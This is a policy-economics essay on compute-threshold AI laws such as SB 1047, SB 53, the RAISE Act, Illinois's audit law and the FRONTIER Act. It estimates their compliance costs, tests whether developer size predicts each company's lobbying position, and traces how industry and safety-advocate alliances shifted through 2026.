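"GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of which apps people use and when developers find it worthwhile to launch one, the paper estimated that the GDPR cut app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

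The losses were that large partly because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of launches removes some future hits along with the failures. The same argument applies to AI laboratories, since investors can't reliably pick the winners there either.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over from apps to AI models. An app can cost almost nothing to launch, so a developer who expects to earn $500 from one will give up if compliance costs $1,000. A developer that has found $190 million for chip time won't give up because compliance costs $3 million. The closest case in AI law is the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, where chip time costs about $190,000 and small firms aren't exempt. If the paperwork there cost $50,000, it would add about a quarter to the cost of the training run, and some small developers might decide not to go ahead.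 The open-source exemption would reduce that cost for those who qualify.

### French firms below 50 employees

French labour law is closer in design to AI laws because it also exempts firms below a threshold. Many duties, including setting up a works council, start at 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 in "Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" (2016).

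Many firms had slightly fewer than 50 employees, and the number of firms dropped sharply from 50 on. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used the size of that drop to estimate how costly the rules were to firms, and found that they acted like a 2.3% tax on labour. Productive firms that should have grown stayed small, which reduced GDP by 3.4% in their main estimate, or by 1.3% if wages had been able to fall freely.

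This shows that exempting small firms can itself do damage and that firms respond to cutoffs, as critics of compute thresholds have predicted AI developers will.

The French cost, though, rose with every worker a firm employed, while the duties in the state AI laws are mostly fixed and so become less of a burden as a developer grows. The state duties also look lighter. A developer with $600 million in revenue might have a payroll of $300 million. A cost of 2.3% of payroll, as in France, would be $6.9 million, more than twice the $3 million bill in the example above. Only the continuing audit would make crossing the threshold more expensive than the French rules.

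Developers can also avoid a compute threshold more easily than a revenue threshold. Few companies would turn away customers to stay below $500 million in revenue, but trimming a planned training run is easy. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. Given the average error of Epoch AI's benchmark method, a model estimated at 8 × 10^25 operations could easily have used anywhere from 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26. Estimates this imprecise could not reveal a cluster of models just below 10^26, but regulators could look for one if they collected compute figures confidentially.

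### Costs for developers below the line

A threshold law can still cost exempt developers money. Most of these costs don't appear in any estimate, and no study seems to isolate them.

Some compliance costs may reach smaller companies through contracts. A large developer that has to report a safety incident in New York within 72 hours could ask its customers to keep logs, report problems within a day and accept inspections. If a start-up with $5 million in revenue spent $10,000 on a lawyer and $25,000 of an engineer's time on these terms, the total would be 0.7% of its revenue. The state laws probably wouldn't lead to many such terms, because they define a critical safety incident so narrowly that most customers will never see one. A law that required developers to monitor for misuse or distillation would give them more reason to pass duties on to customers.

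Price increases should be a smaller problem. A supplier that recovered $3 million from $50 billion in sales would raise its prices by 0.006%.

Legal uncertainty also adds costs for developers near the threshold. The RAISE Act covers a developer that has used "or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, so a company's plans matter as well as its finished models. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording their compute assumptions, their affiliates' revenue, their links to New York and any exceptions. If the memorandum takes $60,000 of legal work and about $40,000 of an engineer's time, it adds 0.06% to the $171 million of chip time in a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

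Uncertainty is more serious for a high-revenue company whose model is just below the compute threshold. If further reinforcement learning raises the model's total training compute from 9 × 10^25 to 1.03 × 10^26 operations, the company needs a full safety framework. A start-up that made the same mistake would have to file only the short report.

Investors might also be cautious because many start-ups hope to be bought by a larger company, and a buyer's revenue counts towards the $500 million test. Suppose a retailer with $10 billion in revenue buys a start-up that has a model above 10^26 FLOP. The retailer has to build a compliance team for $3 million a year, which at a discount rate of 10% makes the start-up worth $30 million less to it. An incumbent that already has a team loses almost nothing. The difference is only 1.5% of a $2 billion purchase, but it favours sales to incumbents.

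Surveys of small businesses are weak evidence of how compute thresholds affect AI developers. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. The figure covers AI laws of every kind, and most small businesses use AI without training any models. His example of an expensive rule is a California regulation, projected to cost businesses more than half a billion dollars, which governs the use of algorithms in fields such as finance and hiring and has no compute threshold.

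### CCIA's $600 billion

The largest estimate in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA claims that the federal government would save about $600 billion through 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws.

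The smaller part of the estimate, $39 billion, comes from cheaper procurement. CCIA assumes that workers who use AI are 15% more productive and that uniform national rules would raise adoption among professional-services contractors by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain on $1.3 trillion of federal contracts over ten years.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It adds up the yearly gains, about $3.2 trillion in total, and multiplies them by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the government usually collects in tax. This attributes the whole gain to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to GDP while state laws remained. If preemption raised the forecast gain by 20%, in line with CCIA's assumption about procurement, the extra tax revenue would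 be about $112 billion.

The total also depends heavily on the method. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had estimated savings of up to $269 billion. The tax part rose from $204 billion to $561 billion because CCIA used a different growth forecast and let the gains build up from year to year.

Even a sound version of this calculation wouldn't show what compute thresholds cost. It estimates money for the federal government and leaves out developers' compliance costs. It also covers state AI laws of every kind. CCIA's count of 131 state laws enacted in 2025 excludes the threshold laws in California, New York and Illinois, because those states enacted them after CCIA's data was last updated on 10 July of that year.

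CCIA expects vendors to build different versions of a tool for different states and to avoid some states altogether. This harm is also a poor fit for threshold laws, which require a developer to produce documents about one model, and those documents largely overlap across states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists real differences, mainly in reporting deadlines and the Illinois audit.

If ten large developers each employed two extra people, at $500,000 per person, to handle the differences between the three states' laws, that duplication would cost roughly $10 million a year, or $100 million over the decade. This is one six-thousandth of CCIA's total. Preemption might not save even that much, because the FRONTIER Act would replace the state duties with similar federal ones, and under the revision that Broadband Breakfast describes, stricter state laws would stay in force alongside them.

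## Whether a developer's size predicts its position on a threshold law

People who allege regulatory capture assume that companies support the laws that favour them. If they are right, a developer's size and its distance from a compute threshold should predict whether it supports a threshold law. Companies took public positions, by letter or signature, on California's SB 1047 in 2024, the EU's code of practice in mid-2025 and California's SB 53 a few weeks later.

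### What economic interest predicts

A developer that cares only about profit should support a threshold law if:

m × ΔR > (F − E) + L

Here m is the developer's profit margin, ΔR is the yearly revenue it wins from rivals that the law holds back, and F − E is the fixed compliance cost it isn't already paying. L is its expected yearly loss from penalties, lawsuits and delayed releases.

A threshold law can impose large costs on an incumbent and also bring it large gains at its rivals' expense. Suppose an incumbent with $20 billion in annual revenue would pay $5 million a year in new compliance costs and faces a 1% yearly chance that a court order delays a release at a cost of $1 billion. Its expected cost is $15 million a year. At a 20% margin, it breaks even if the law brings it another $75 million in annual revenue, or 0.375% of its sales. Nobody can forecast a rival's losses that precisely,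 so an incumbent's economic interest doesn't clearly predict its position.

The other developers are easier to predict:

- A developer about to cross the threshold should oppose the law. It has little of the required work in place, and its main rivals are richer companies that can absorb the cost.
- A developer well below the threshold should stay silent or mildly support the law, because it owes nothing and its larger rivals owe something.
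- An open-weight developer should oppose a law that holds it responsible for copies it can't control. If a law requires only documents, its size should matter more than its openness.

Investors don't fit neatly into any of these groups. A fund that mostly backs small start-ups will probably take the same position as a developer well below the threshold, unless it also holds a large stake in an incumbent.

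### SB 1047's terms

SB 1047 asked for much more than SB 53 does. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that both houses passed, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Its developer would have had to:

- secure the model, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol before starting to train it;
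- test before release whether it could cause mass casualties or similarly severe harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The largest penalties depended on the cost of training, not on revenue. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat was up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a run costing $190 million, the maximums would be $19 million and $57 million for both Google and a start-up with no sales. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

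Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million on it. Otherwise, the original developer had to take reasonable care that modified copies wouldn't cause severe harm. This was a heavy burden for a company that publishes its weights, although the shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled.

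Lawmakers had already made the fine-tuning rule easier for developers of very large open models. Before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the rule, a modified model counted as a derivative of the original until the modifier used more than 25% of the original compute. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, that is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight times the final threshold.

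The final text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy below the compute threshold as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The original developer would then not have been responsible for cheaper fine-tuning, which is the most common kind.

### Who supported and opposed SB 1047

Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, were the two clearest exceptions to the industry's opposition. Epoch AI estimates that no developer had released a model above 10^26 FLOP by then. Anthropic and xAI were among the most likely to cross that threshold soon, and both had far less revenue than Google.

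Anthropic did not initially support California's SB 1047. In July 2024, it asked the Assembly for a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024). Most would have lowered its own costs, but some would also have protected smaller companies. It wanted the state to be able to raise the compute threshold but not lower it. It also wanted people who modified a model to become responsible for it only if they spent more than $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Anthropic would not have made these two requests if it had been trying to burden its smaller rivals.

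Anthropic also proposed that a developer should share liability for an actual catastrophe if weaknesses in its safety protocol contributed to it. That would have exposed Anthropic itself to very large claims.

Lawmakers adopted many of the changes, and on 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. The company expected the bill to affect large laboratories, including its own, "while largely exempting smaller players".

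Musk supported the bill without such detailed conditions, according to CalMatters (2024). Fortune (2024) also named Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, among the bill's supporters.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill the same day Anthropic wrote to Newsom. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concern national security, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols, though it didn't propose any amendments.

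Preferring federal rules also placed little burden on OpenAI at the time. It listed three bills in Congress that it supported, which would have backed the US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have imposed duties on a company like itself.

Google and Meta also criticised the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a legislative analysis that listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as opposed. Local News Matters (2024) and ThePrint both report that Google and Meta complained, but Local News Matters attributes to Google the claim that the bill would make California one of the least favourable places for AI development, while ThePrint attributes much the same claim to Meta.

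Hugging Face joined the nonprofits Mozilla and EleutherAI in August 2024 in a letter about the bill's effects on open-source AI.

The loudest opposition came on behalf of companies that the bill didn't cover. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website urging voters to lobby against it. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, organised letters from founders, and more than 130 signed one that said the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Wiener replied that the bill's spending conditions would exempt most smaller start-ups (Ghaffary, 2024).

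The founders claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, which Wiener called "categorically false". The claim probably came from earlier drafts, which required developers to certify some facts under penalty of perjury. Lying in a certificate is very different from failing to foresee misuse, and the final bill required a signed statement instead.

The founders' argument about open weights was stronger. According to CalMatters, opponents expected that fear of liability would discourage companies from releasing open models. A start-up that builds on Meta's Llama could therefore be harmed even if it never trained a large model. The prediction for companies well below the threshold doesn't account for this indirect harm.

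Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation. But Newsom had objected that small models might be just as dangerous as large ones, which implied a law covering more developers. Such a law would have been worse for most of the start-ups that had asked him for a veto.

### Signing the EU code

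Signing the EU code differs from supporting a bill, because the AI Act applies to a company whether or not it signs, and signing doesn't raise a rival's costs. A profit-seeking developer should sign if following the code is cheaper than proving compliance another way. Following the code is probably cheaper for an incumbent that already does most of the work, but this is less likely for an open-weight developer that can't control its models after release.

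In August 2025, the European Commission listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal fits the prediction for open-weight developers, but Mistral's signature doesn't. xAI's choice is harder to explain by compliance costs, because the one chapter it accepted, on safety, applies only to models with systemic risk and is probably the most expensive of the three.

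Smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Cohere also signed. They aren't among the 12 developers that Epoch AI places above 10^25 FLOP, so the safety chapter may have required nothing of them. We can infer little about small developers in general from their signatures, because the list leaves out those that considered signing and decided against it.

### The bargaining over SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a working group whose three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed the bill. Senator Scott Wiener drafted SB 53 to match the group's findings, according to KQED. His office described SB 53 as turning the AI labs' voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field".

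The bill relied on compute alone until the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added its $100 million revenue test in July 2025. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 concessions to opponents since then. Besides raising the revenue test to $500 million and dropping the audits, these changes:

- ended whistleblower protection for contractors;
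- made developers' assessments of internal-use risks confidential;
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- overrode local rules on frontier models.

The higher revenue test probably didn't exempt any existing developer. A company benefited only if it had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and had revenue between $100 million and $500 million. The companies most likely to be above the compute threshold at the time were OpenAI, xAI and perhaps Anthropic. OpenAI earned billions of dollars a year, and xAI's total included revenue from the social network X, with which it had merged in March 2025. The change therefore mostly protected future start-ups, while removing the audits saved the incumbents money.

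These concessions won over few of the registered opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill in both July and September. The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups remained opposed unless lawmakers amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, so the list of opponents may understate the effect of the concessions.

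Anthropic was the main company to change its position, endorsing SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. By then, the bill met most of the requests Anthropic had made about SB 1047. It let developers write their own safety frameworks, allowed 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours, created no new regulator and left out the identity checks on cloud customers. It didn't include the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had proposed.

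Anthropic told the legislature that without the law, laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. This is partly an argument from self-interest, since a company that already pays for such work gains if its rivals have to pay too. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published safety frameworks, and neither endorsed the bill before it passed.

The trade groups' objections are the best evidence in these cases that large companies wanted to extend the rules to smaller ones. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet jointly argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and complained that the revenue test left out small companies with powerful models. CCIA's members include Google and Meta. The groups could cite Newsom's working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size.

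Removing the revenue test wouldn't have covered the trade groups' own example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, because DeepSeek-V3 was far below the compute threshold. The groups may have wanted small rivals to bear the same costs, or they may have wanted a broader bill because more people would have opposed it. In the same letter, they asked for lighter penalties, a 60-day period to correct violations and narrower whistleblower rules, all of which would have lowered their own members' costs.

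### Predictions compared with positions

The table gives incumbents no score on the two California bills because economic interest does not clearly predict their position. The "well below" category includes investors that speak for small companies.

| Measure | Company or investor | Type | Predicted | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | OpenAI | Incumbent | Unclear | Opposed | Not scored |
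| SB 1047 | Google | Incumbent | Unclear | Opposed unless amended | Not scored |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | About to cross | Oppose | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Miss |
| SB 1047 | xAI (Musk) | About to cross | Oppose | Supported | Miss |
| SB 1047 | Meta | Open-weight | Oppose | Critical | Hit |
| SB 1047 | Hugging Face | Open-weight host | Oppose | Critical | Hit |
| SB 1047 | Y Combinator | Well below | Silence or mild support | Opposed | Miss |
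| SB 1047 | Andreessen Horowitz | Well below | Silence or mild support | Opposed | Miss |
| EU code | OpenAI | Incumbent | Sign | Signed | Hit |
| EU code | Google | Incumbent | Sign | Signed | Hit |
| EU code | Anthropic | Incumbent | Sign | Signed | Hit |
| EU code | xAI | Incumbent | Sign | Signed one chapter of three | Partial |
| EU code | Mistral | Open-weight | Refuse | Signed | Miss |
| EU code | Meta | Open-weight | Refuse | Refused | Hit |
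| SB 53 | Anthropic | Incumbent | Unclear | Supported | Not scored |
| SB 53 | OpenAI | Incumbent | Unclear | Accepted it after passage | Not scored |
| SB 53 | Google | Incumbent | Unclear | No registered position | Not scored |
| SB 53 | Meta | Open-weight | No strong opposition | No registered position | Hit |
| SB 53 | Small AI firms such as Elicit | Well below | Silence or mild support | Supported | Hit |

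Eight predictions were right, five were wrong and one was partly right. Flipping a coin for each prediction would give a 29% chance of getting at least eight of the 13 clear results right. Three of the correct predictions were also easy, because most large American developers signed the EU code.

The predictions were least accurate on SB 1047, the strictest of the three measures, with two right and four wrong. A much simpler rule, that AI companies and their investors oppose new duties, correctly predicts six of the eight positions on that bill.

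The score depends on several judgment calls. Counting Anthropic as an incumbent in 2024 would remove one miss, and counting CCIA's letter on SB 53 as Meta's own position would turn one hit into a miss. According to Transformer, every major AI company, including Anthropic, was either lobbying against SB 1047 in 2024 or belonged to a group that was. A company doesn't necessarily agree with everything its trade group does, but a member without a registered position isn't necessarily neutral either.

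The 19 rows also cover only nine named companies and investors and one group of small firms. Meta accounts for three of the eight hits, and its consistent opposition to such rules could explain all three. The sample leaves out nearly all the companies that said nothing, which probably include most small developers.

### Other explanations

A bill's terms seem to explain a developer's position better than the developer's size does. Anthropic went from withholding its support for SB 1047 to cautious approval within a month, after the bill was amended, while its size and distance from the threshold barely changed. Most companies resisted SB 1047, which included damages, audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases. SB 53 mostly required documents, and individual developers resisted it less. This pattern fits both ordinary cost avoidance and a sincere belief that SB 1047 was badly designed.

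Beliefs about risk most naturally explain the positions of Anthropic and Musk, who were both warning about catastrophic risks well before 2024. Such beliefs may also help explain the position of Elicit, a small company that makes an AI research assistant and grew out of a nonprofit working on AI safety. But beliefs are hard to separate from interests. In August 2024, Musk was suing OpenAI and his company xAI was trying to catch up with it, so he may have welcomed a law that slowed the leaders, although the law would also have covered xAI once it crossed the threshold. OpenAI described safe AI development as its founding purpose and still opposed the bill, so concern about risk doesn't reliably lead to support for a particular law.

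Whether a company publishes its weights predicts its position better than its size does. It correctly predicts four of the five positions taken by open-weight companies, all but Mistral's. Jurisdiction probably explains that exception, since Mistral can't easily leave Europe, but it doesn't explain much about the other companies' positions. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are all headquartered in California, and they took different positions on both the state bills and the EU code.

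Investors' portfolios could explain why Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fought a bill that exempted most of their start-ups. Transformer points out that both own stakes in OpenAI, which the bill would have covered. Andreessen Horowitz later argued for revenue thresholds, which help start-ups but would normally cover OpenAI. However, the $100 billion cutoff it viewed more favourably would have exempted OpenAI too, so its position is consistent with protecting both its start-ups and its stake in OpenAI.

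Reputation matters too, particularly for Anthropic, which presents itself to customers and recruits as the safety-focused laboratory. Supporting SB 53 strengthened that image and committed Anthropic to little that was new, because it already did most of what the bill required. Its 2024 liability proposal is better evidence of sincerity because it could have been expensive. Reputation can also discourage open opposition. OpenAI and Google would have found it awkward to campaign against a bill that largely turned their own public commitments into law, which may be part of why neither registered a position.

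Research on corporate influence suggests looking at how companies change laws as well as whether they support them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that emphasised the wrong goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 direct advocacy and ten influence over academics. These are informed opinions rather than measurements of influence.

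SB 53's history looks more like the weak regulation those experts described than the barrier against start-ups that Sacks describes. Opponents won lower penalties, no audits and a higher revenue test, while the trade groups' request to cover smaller developers more fully failed. The legislative record doesn't show which company asked for which change, so it doesn't establish how much of this was due to the incumbents.

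## Whether alliances over threshold laws last

If a company's position on a bill depends more on the bill's terms than on the company's size, an alliance behind a threshold law should last only until the terms change. Legislators and companies changed the terms several times between July 2025 and December 2026, and few of the alliances survived intact.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and small groups

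The economist Bruce Yandle described one kind of alliance in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they objected to drinking, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans. Bootleggers had a financial interest in keeping the bans because legal sellers had to close for the day. The alliance didn't require the two groups to meet.

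In AI policy, the Baptists in Yandle's theory are people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootlegger is a company that expects a law to hurt its rivals. The theory predicts that their alliance will last as long as the bill has both a clause that protects people and a clause that benefits the company financially. Removing either clause should drive one partner away, even if the rest of the bill stays the same.

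Preemption could be the clause that pays. The formula for a developer that cares only about profit compares its gains from rivals (m × ΔR) with its new compliance cost (F − E) and its expected losses from penalties and delays (L). A federal law that overrides state laws adds a yearly saving, S:

m × ΔR + S > (F − E) + L

Suppose a federal bill would cost a developer $20 million a year and bring it $5 million in profit from rivals. Avoiding the differences between today's three state laws might save it $1 million, the cost of two employees, so it should oppose the bill. But if it sees a 5% yearly chance that some future state audit rule will delay a release, at a cost of $1 billion, the expected savings rise to $51 million and it should support the bill. If Congress then lets stricter state laws stand, most of those savings disappear and the developer should oppose the bill again.

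Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains who takes part in such fights. Suppose a $10 million campaign would defeat a bill. If the bill would cost five large developers $30 million each, any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If it would instead cost 1,000 start-ups $50,000 each, they would lose $50 million together, but none would pay for the campaign alone, and each would rather let the others pay. An investor that owned a quarter of every start-up would lose $12.5 million, so it might pay for the campaign.

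Olson's theory therefore predicts that a few large companies and investors will react first when a bill's terms change, and that lawmakers will hear from small developers mainly through their investors. It doesn't predict which side any of them will take.

### Ceilings and floors

Congress can limit state laws in several ways:

- A moratorium stops states from regulating and puts no federal rule in place of theirs.
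- Ceiling preemption sets a federal rule that states may not exceed.
- Floor preemption sets a federal minimum, and stricter state laws survive.
- Conflict preemption, the default if Congress says nothing, displaces a state law only where a company can't obey both laws or the state law obstructs the federal one.

Whether the FRONTIER Act sets a ceiling or a floor for state rules matters most to mid-sized developers. A company with a model above 10^26 FLOP, $600 million in yearly revenue and $200 million in yearly AI spending will have to hire an auditor under Illinois law from 2028, but it spends too little to fall into the Act's audit tier. It would therefore avoid an audit only if the Act set a ceiling. Either way, an incumbent must submit to outside review, and a start-up with $100 million in revenue is exempt from the audit.

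The fight over preemption has mostly involved the largest developers, their trade groups and a venture capital firm, as Olson would expect, rather than companies like this one, which would have been the most active if cost alone decided who took part.

### The 2025 ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. By the time the Senate voted on it, the ban applied to states that took a share of $500 million in new federal broadband money. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes who was on each side.

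OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta funds, said it was buying more than $1 million of advertising in support of the ban. The alliance included incumbents and a start-up investor, as well as companies that publish their model weights and companies that don't, but its members wanted different things. OpenAI asked for a voluntary national framework and Google for a unified one, neither of which the ban offered, while a16z wanted to override state restrictions on model development.

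Anthropic and Microsoft didn't mention preemption in their submissions, but Anthropic belonged to TechNet, a trade group that proposed a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed.

The opponents were just as mixed, and included Democrats in Congress, more than 140 civil society groups, dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general, and the right-wing House Freedom Caucus. To win over Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, the ban's sponsors cut it to five years and tried to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. The Institute for Law & AI doubted that the exemptions would work. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

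This coalition was less firm than its margin suggests. According to Obsolete, only five Republican senators had objected or voiced concern a few days earlier, so most of the others probably joined once the ban was already failing.

The Republican split lasted, though. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The following February, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a law much like California's. His bill covered developers above 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. The White House told the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died there (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

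The Utah bill already exempted almost every small developer, so sparing start-ups can't have been the White House's main concern.

### Election money

The companies next fought through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

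According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic supported Public First indirectly, giving millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million himself.

In June 2026 the networks spent against each other in a Democratic primary for a New York seat in the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, which is a threshold law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

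Leading the Future also lost some of its allies because of the victory. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman dropped plans for another $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. In mid-October, Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Meta, which was spending separately, took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics, according to a journalist quoted by thezvi. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

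Public opposition had made the alliance harder to stay in, particularly for an employer whose staff disagreed with it. No change in a bill's terms explains these withdrawals. Andreessen and Horowitz were less exposed to public and staff pressure. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future intends to keep spending in 2028.

The results are a poor guide to either network's influence:

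| Network | Spending | Candidates it backed | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Over $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races uncalled |

NDTV Profit's figures put Leading the Future's success rate at 85% and Public First's at 59%. But many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, and Public First spent nearly a quarter of its money on one primary that it lost. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the largest of those, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

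Winning candidates didn't always agree with their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois adopted the strictest of the state laws on 6 July 2026, and the 2025 alliance split over it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the law, while a start-up lobby backed by a16z opposed it. The law requires annual outside audits, a requirement that opponents of SB 53 had removed from California's bill a year earlier. In little more than a year, OpenAI had moved from asking for a voluntary national framework to endorsing compulsory state audits, although its president remained allied with a16z in election spending until after the June primary.

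Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, with the override ending after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the federal law would take over the frontier safety rules in California, New York and Illinois.

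The draft displeased people who usually disagree with each other. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. They feared technology companies would use the freeze to get state laws struck down in court.

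The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, took up the draft's safety provisions. Its Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about existing state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would preserve state laws of general application, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for minors.

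The bill attracted some safety organisations that wanted outside checks on developers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that had promoted independent verification, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for such verification. It praised the licensing of competing verifiers and the government's power to revoke a licence. Fathom also wanted the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe was imminent.

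Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill. Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, wasn't one of them. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, nevertheless told an industry conference in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits.

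This looks like the alliance Yandle described. The federal safety rules would satisfy the advocates, and relief from state rules would reward the companies. But the advocates' support depended on getting enough safety in exchange for giving up state laws.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published on 16 October, offered the advocates a worse deal. It would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, almost the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act. In return, it would have let evaluators certify themselves and required the Commerce Department to go to court before blocking a model.

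Stanciuc reports that Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer named those two clauses as the main ways the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Both clauses would have helped Anthropic, but neither concerned which developers the bill covered.

A supporter of regulation could also have objected to the size test, since it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. But the published complaints focused on what covered companies would have to do. Only Sacks, arguing from the opposite side, emphasized the 10^25 threshold.

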